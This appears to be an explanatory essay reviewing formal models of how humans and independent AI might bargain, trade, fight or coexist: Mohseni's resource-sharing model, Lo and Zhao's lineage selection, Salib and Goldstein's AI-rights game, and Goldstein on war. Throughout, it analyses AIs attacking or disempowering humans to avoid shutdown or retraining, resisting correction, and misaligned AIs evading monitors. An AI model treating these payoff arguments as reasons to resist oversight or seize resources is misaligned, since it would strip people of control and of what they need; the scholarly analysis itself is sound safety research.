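In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x*, and the AI uses the rest for its own goal. Six quantities matter:

- κ is the AI's capability, or how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources when it is fully productive.
- *x̄* is the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. The AI is fully productive only if humans get at least this much.
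- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that remains if humans get less than *x̄*. At 0 it can do nothing without humans, and at 1 it loses nothing.
- *x*ₕ is the share that leaves humans exactly as well off as before AI.
- α is the AI's alignment, the weight it puts on the human payoff relative to its own goal.
- γ is the cost that humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could make with all the resources at full productivity.

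Before AI, humans had all the resources. If AI makes resources five times as productive for humans, humans need only a fifth of the total to be as well off as before, so *x*ₕ is 0.2.

Suppose an AI has no goodwill, with κ = 10, θ = 0.5 and *x̄* = 0.05. With all the resources and no human help, it would make 10 × 0.5 = 5. If it works with humans and leaves them a share *x*, it makes 10 × (1 − *x*), which is more than 5 if *x* is below 0.5. Humans gain if *x* is above 0.2. Any share between 0.2 and 0.5 therefore leaves both better off than they would be without each other.

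In general, the AI will give up at most 1 − θ, the fraction of its output that depends on humans. Humans need more than *x*ₕ, and the AI needs them to have at least *x̄*. A deal that is good for both therefore exists only if

θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

Capability, κ, does not appear in this condition, because a more capable AI gains more from human help but also achieves more without it. If κ were 1,000, the AI would make 500 alone and 1,000 × (1 − *x*) with humans, and the acceptable shares would be the same.

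When *x*ₕ is 0.2, exchange can work only while θ is below 0.8, or below 0.7 if *x̄* is 0.3. An AI with a θ of 0.9 would give up at most a tenth of the resources, half of what humans need.

Greater capability therefore ends this kind of partnership only if it makes the AI more independent. Mohseni assumes it will, once AI can do all the work that people do and robots can run the supply chain for computing. But new tasks for people might keep appearing. AI could also make people so productive that they need very few resources. If resources became fifty times as productive when people used them, *x*ₕ would be 0.02, and exchange could work until θ reached 0.98, provided *x̄* was no higher than 0.02. At full independence, though, an AI without goodwill gains nothing by leaving humans even a small share.

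### A good deal may exist without being the one they make

Even an AI that depends completely on humans may treat them badly if it has most of the bargaining power, for example because it can wait longer or act faster. Mohseni measures the human payoff as 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, *s* and *x* are both 1, so the payoff is 0.63. Suppose that *s* is 5, *x̄* is 0.05, and humans would lose 80 per cent of their old payoff if bargaining failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them little more than 0.05, just enough to keep them working. Their payoff would be about 0.22, roughly a third of their payoff before AI.

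Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but the two sides reached one without goodwill in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so they are not probabilities. But they show that bargaining power can matter a great deal even while the AI still needs people.

If several AIs compete for human partners, they will bid up the human share, as the competing bakeries did for the mill's flour, but none will bid more than 1 − θ. Competition therefore helps humans get the full value of their work but doesn't make that work more valuable.

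Humans may also have leverage because they can do damage. Suppose κ is 100 and θ is 0.9, so the AI would make 90 alone, but humans could destroy 15 if bargaining failed. That would leave the AI with 75, so it would rather give humans up to a quarter of the resources than fight, and humans need only a fifth. With both kinds of leverage, humans can stay above their baseline only if *x*ₕ is below 1 − θ + γ, which here is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25.

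Mohseni does not count this as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist. Humans' leverage may also shrink. If κ rises to 1,000 and humans can still destroy only 15, γ falls from 0.15 to 0.015, and the AI will give up at most 11.5 per cent.

### How much goodwill would have to replace need

Once an AI is fully independent and can no longer be hurt by humans, humans stay above their baseline only if the AI cares about them. When κ is 10, the AI gives up 2 units of its own goal by leaving humans a fifth of the resources, which gives them a payoff of 0.63. It prefers this to leaving them nothing only if α × 0.63 is greater than (1 − α) × 2, so α must be at least 0.76. When κ is 100, the AI gives up 20 units for the same human payoff, and α must be at least 0.97.

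An AI with an α of 0.76 gives a unit of human payoff about three times as much weight as a unit of its own goal, and an AI with an α of 0.97 gives it 32 times as much. The exact numbers depend on the units used for the two payoffs, which have no natural common scale. Mohseni therefore relies on the direction of the change, with a more capable AI having to be closer to perfectly aligned.

That conclusion depends on what Mohseni calls *insatiable goals*, meaning that as capability grows, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI, relative to its value to humans, rises without limit. Instrumental convergence supports part of this assumption, since almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources. But it doesn't show that the AI's use for resources will always grow faster than people's ability to live well on less. If κ rises from 10 to 100 while *s* rises from 5 to 50, humans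 need only 2 per cent of the resources, and the minimum α is 0.76 again.

Mohseni's computations also depended heavily on whether the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability. When it did, about 42 per cent of the parameter combinations required an α of at least 0.9, compared with none when the value stayed fixed.

### Which humans keep leverage

As with the competing mills, a supplier keeps its leverage only if others cannot undercut it. Proposals to control AI through chips and data centres would create such a supplier. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on, and κ is 100. This group stays above its baseline without any goodwill from the AI until θ passes 0.92. To stay above theirs, the other 95 per cent need the AI to have an α of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9.

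The large gap comes from assuming that the majority have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If they had the same bargaining power as the small group and no more to lose, they would need no goodwill when θ is 0.5. But the assumption seems reasonable for people whom an AI can easily replace. Mohseni compares them to the citizens of states that raise little tax revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their people. The majority's fate would then depend on whether the people who control the chips care about them.

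### Whether competition among AIs favours helpful ones

The discussion so far covers a single AI with fixed goals. In practice there are many AI systems, and developers copy some and retire others. An AI that leaves resources to humans has fewer for its own growth than one that keeps everything.

Mohseni calculates how strong sanctions must be to offset this. Suppose aligned AIs leave a fifth of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take half the resources of each one they catch, misaligned AIs lose 25 per cent on average, which is more than aligned AIs give up, so they die out. If the monitors take only 30 per cent, the average loss falls to 15 per cent and misaligned AIs spread. When the AIs themselves are the monitors, the outcome also depends on how many are misaligned at the start, because misaligned AIs don't report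 each other. With the stronger sanction, misaligned AIs die out if they start as less than a fifth of the population, but take over if they start as more.

Lo and Zhao ask whether depending on humans could itself give helpful AIs an advantage. They call the copies of one AI model a *lineage*. In their setup, during each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either spends part of its resources on a service to humans or uses them all to create more copies. A behaviour becomes common if the lineages that show it grow faster, even if the copies have no intentions.

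Dependence on humans does not by itself favour AI lineages that help them. Suppose one lineage improves public health, and the healthier population becomes better at maintaining data centres. Like the villagers behind the dike, all the lineages benefit from the better data centres, but only the helpful one gave up resources for them. The others therefore grow faster and replace it, even though they all need humans.

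Helping can spread if humans reward the particular copies that help. Lo and Zhao focus on failures that affect every copy in a lineage at once, such as a hardware shortage or a fault in shared software. If humans mainly restore the copies that have helped them, helping works as insurance against these failures.

Suppose a failure happens in 5 per cent of cycles, helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources, and no copy can recover from a failure without human aid. In a normal cycle, a helpful copy leaves 1.8 successors and a self-directed one leaves 2. In a cycle with a failure, a helpful copy leaves 1 and a self-directed one leaves none.

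A lineage that never helps disappears at the first failure. If half of its copies help, it grows by a factor of 1.9 in normal cycles and halves in a failure. After 20 cycles with one failure, it is about 1.4 times as large as a lineage in which every copy helps. Half is the best proportion here, equal to the chance of failure (0.05) divided by the share of resources that helping uses (0.10).

This insurance works only if some copies help while others do not. If all the copies in a lineage did the same thing in each cycle, mixing the two behaviours would not spread the risk.

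### Two thresholds for helpful AI

If failures are rarer, say 2 per cent of cycles, competition favours helping at most 20 per cent of the time. Even that requires humans to be good at recognising which copies have helped. If they restore helpful copies with probability *q* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *q*, *q* must be above about 0.86. Below that, self-directed copies are restored so often anyway that helping is not worthwhile, even for AIs that cannot restore themselves.

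The AIs must also remain bad at restoring themselves. Suppose humans identify helpful copies perfectly, and a lineage that never helps can restore a quarter as many copies as humans could. Switching 1 per cent of its copies to helping would give it 4 per cent more survivors after a failure but 0.1 per cent less growth in normal cycles. If 2 per cent of cycles end in failure, the average gain is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 per cent and the average loss is 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 per cent, so helping reduces the lineage's average growth. The gain and loss are equal when the lineage can restore about 20 per cent as many copies as humans could. Above that level, competition favours no helping at all, however accurately humans identify helpful copies.

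Competition can itself push AIs past these thresholds:

- A lineage can invest in its own backups and repairs. Once a unit of resources buys more protection this way than by helping humans, competition favours switching completely.
- AI growth can stretch human help too thin. Suppose a lineage can restore 3 per cent as many copies as humans can. If the number of copies grows tenfold and humans can do no more repairs in total than before, the figure rises to 30 per cent.
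- Humans may stop checking which AIs are helpful. Checking takes effort, and everyone benefits from the helpful AIs that result, so each person does better by leaving the work to others.

Regular rewards would work better than help after failures alone. If humans are 90 per cent accurate and helping still uses a tenth of a copy's resources, a reward worth an eighth of the copy's normal earnings is enough to make helping the better choice in every cycle. But humans would have to keep providing the reward. Lo and Zhao calculate that if people install helpful AIs by controlling which ones developers deploy, and then stop favouring them, the helpful AIs can lose over 90 per cent of their share to self-directed rivals within one human generation.

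Some help may also be too little for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, self-directed AIs harm the human population, and the harm grows as AIs become more numerous. If the AIs cannot restore themselves, the harm is self-limiting, because a shrinking human population leaves the AIs more exposed to failures. A weaker form of Butler's idea therefore holds in that case, since the AIs cannot drive the human population to zero.

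If AIs can grow without humans, the outcome may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with failures at different times. In 52 per cent of them, AIs became helpful enough for humans to keep growing within ten human generations. Of the two runs they describe in detail, humans did well in the one where early failures slowed the growth of AI and declined in the one with few early failures.

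Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values. Their model leaves out the companies that decide which systems to restore. A company will mostly restore systems that make money, and these may not be the ones that benefit people in general.

### Trade and legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a legal remedy for the same problem in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Under current law an AI system is its developer's property. If an AI's goals overlap 40 per cent with its developer's, the developer would prefer to replace it with one whose goals overlap 80 per cent. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to disempower humans first. The table shows the payoffs Salib and Goldstein assume, with the AI's first. "Attack" includes anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting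 down or retraining the AI counts.

| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects to be shut down.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Suppose that, with this right, an AI that obeyed humans who exploit it got 1,500 instead of 0, leaving the humans with 3,500. The AI would then do better by obeying than by rebelling, which gives it 1,000. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work, because humans would have to leave the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 themselves, which together exceed 3,999. Humans would also gain by taking the right away again.

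Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, but not a promise by either side not to destroy the other, because there might be nobody left to sue. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking.

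Under the proposal, humans also gain from honouring the rights. But some danger remains, because mutual attack is still an equilibrium. An agent that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, trading is worthwhile only if each side is at least 50 per cent confident that the other will trade. If it is worth 10,000, about 17 per cent is enough.

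The calculation also gives distant trades the same value as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades required, but that is true only if the discount is small enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking yields more. Frequent trades would ease this problem, since little discounting happens between them.

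The argument's greatest limitation is that it covers AI of roughly human power, with wide margins on either side. Salib and Goldstein set aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity, because these may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They think comparative advantage could keep people valuable long after AI surpasses them at every task. Mohseni replies that an AI's gains from trade fall to zero as it becomes fully independent of humans. Trade could speed this up, since an AI could use the computing time it earns to learn to do without them.

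### Why war with AI may be harder to avoid

Trade makes peace more valuable, but earlier sections showed that agents sometimes fight even when both would prefer a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that the common causes of war would be especially strong between humans and AIs about as powerful as humans.

The two sides might badly disagree about who would win a war. Suppose they are dividing a prize of 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. If humans think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning and the AI thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, humans will accept no less than 0.7 and the AI no less than 0.5. Those demands add up to 1.2, so no division would satisfy both. States can judge their chances by studying each other's past wars and familiar weapons, but humans and AI have never fought a war. Scores on AI capability tests are hard to translate into a chance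 of victory. People may also be overconfident because they think of AI only as an obedient tool.

Power may also shift quickly. More computing power, sudden new abilities or AI research done by AI could make an AI much stronger before the two sides can adjust their agreement. Like a rising state, the AI cannot easily commit to keeping today's terms once it is stronger. Settling some of the disputes would also shift power. For example, an AI would become weaker by agreeing to an off switch, and humans would become weaker relative to an AI by letting it improve itself.

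A war between humans and AI could be hard to limit once it began. Human armies often observe obvious limits, such as stopping at a coast or not using nuclear weapons. They may also spare the other side's civilians so that it will spare theirs. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own to protect, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, slowing their growth, trading more, giving AI systems a part in democratic politics and perhaps giving them a territory such as Antarctica. Slower growth would address the shift in power most directly, but it would work only if an AI that wanted to improve itself accepted the limit or couldn't escape it.

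Mohseni's model contains a less violent version of the same commitment problem. Humans who can still halt the development of independent AI will do so if they expect a worse deal later, even if some later deal would be better for both sides. In one example, this happened in 65 per cent of the possible later situations when the AI had no goodwill, and in 86 per cent when its goodwill, α, was 0.8. Moderate goodwill made the problem worse because it gave humans a better present deal to protect. The halts disappeared only when α was above about 0.995, though a reliable promise from the AI would also have prevented them.

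Humans' ability to hurt an AI therefore has opposite effects in these arguments. Mohseni recommends preserving it because it may become the only leverage humans have. In Salib and Goldstein's game, humans' power to shut an AI down gives the AI a reason to attack. Such a threat is more likely to keep the peace if the AI cannot remove the threat by striking first and trusts humans not to carry it out while the AI keeps its side of the deal.

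### An AI with no reason to harm anyone

In a 2024 essay, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. People who mainly want to live comfortably would need only a small part of a very large economy. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking what they have, they are no worse off when it stops needing them.

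Mohseni accepts this last point. Mutualism ends once an AI neither needs humans nor cares about them, but humans become worse off only if the AI also wants something they have. It could get that without a war, for example by outbidding them for land and energy.

Whether an advanced AI would want to leave humans the resources they need depends largely on whether its goals can be fully satisfied. Suppose an AI can achieve everything it wants with 60 per cent of the world's resources, and humans need 20 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent is worth nothing to the AI, so even the slightest goodwill is enough for it to leave humans what they need. An AI that wants as much of something as possible has a use for all the resources. Even an AI with a limited goal might take more than it needs, as a reserve against accidents or rivals.

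Limited goals would also have to be common among AIs, because one AI with modest goals does not protect people from another whose goals have no limit. Mohseni shows that when several AIs care about people, each would rather leave the others to provide for humans. If AIs that keep more for themselves grow faster, a single AI that cares too little about humans can gain ground until the human share falls to *x*ₕ or below.

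Besides comfort, people may value being able to correct an AI. Even an AI with limited goals then has a reason to resist, since a correction could stop it from achieving them. Suppose humans care equally about control and consumption, and the AI fully achieves its goal unless they correct it. If they have full control and would correct the AI half of the time, a very powerful AI accepts this only if α is at least 0.5. If they would always correct it, α must be at least 0.67. Unlike the earlier requirement, this one does not rise with the AI's capability.

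### Who would enforce the rules

Institutions might keep humans safe even from an AI that has insatiable goals and doesn't need humans. Many weak people are safe from stronger neighbours because courts and police protect them. Hanson, for example, thinks humans could live on income from their property under laws that AI systems also accept.

Mohseni answers that somebody has to enforce those laws. Human institutions can do so only while they can penalize violations enough to deter the AI, and that leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable. If another AI enforces the laws, people depend on that AI's goals. If designers build an AI that cannot or will not break the law, they have solved a form of the alignment problem. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, people depend on whoever controls it.

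This answer is weaker when many AIs restrain one another. An AI might defend human property rights without caring about humans if weakening those rights would put its own property at risk. The protection would last only while AIs could not easily write a rule that protected their own property but not that of humans.

Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind an AI to future terms while humans can still halt the transition to independent AI. The AI then has a reason to accept good terms, because humans may otherwise stop its development. Once the AI is independent, humans would have to negotiate from a weaker position, and any agreement would have to bind an AI that may be able to outthink whoever enforces it.
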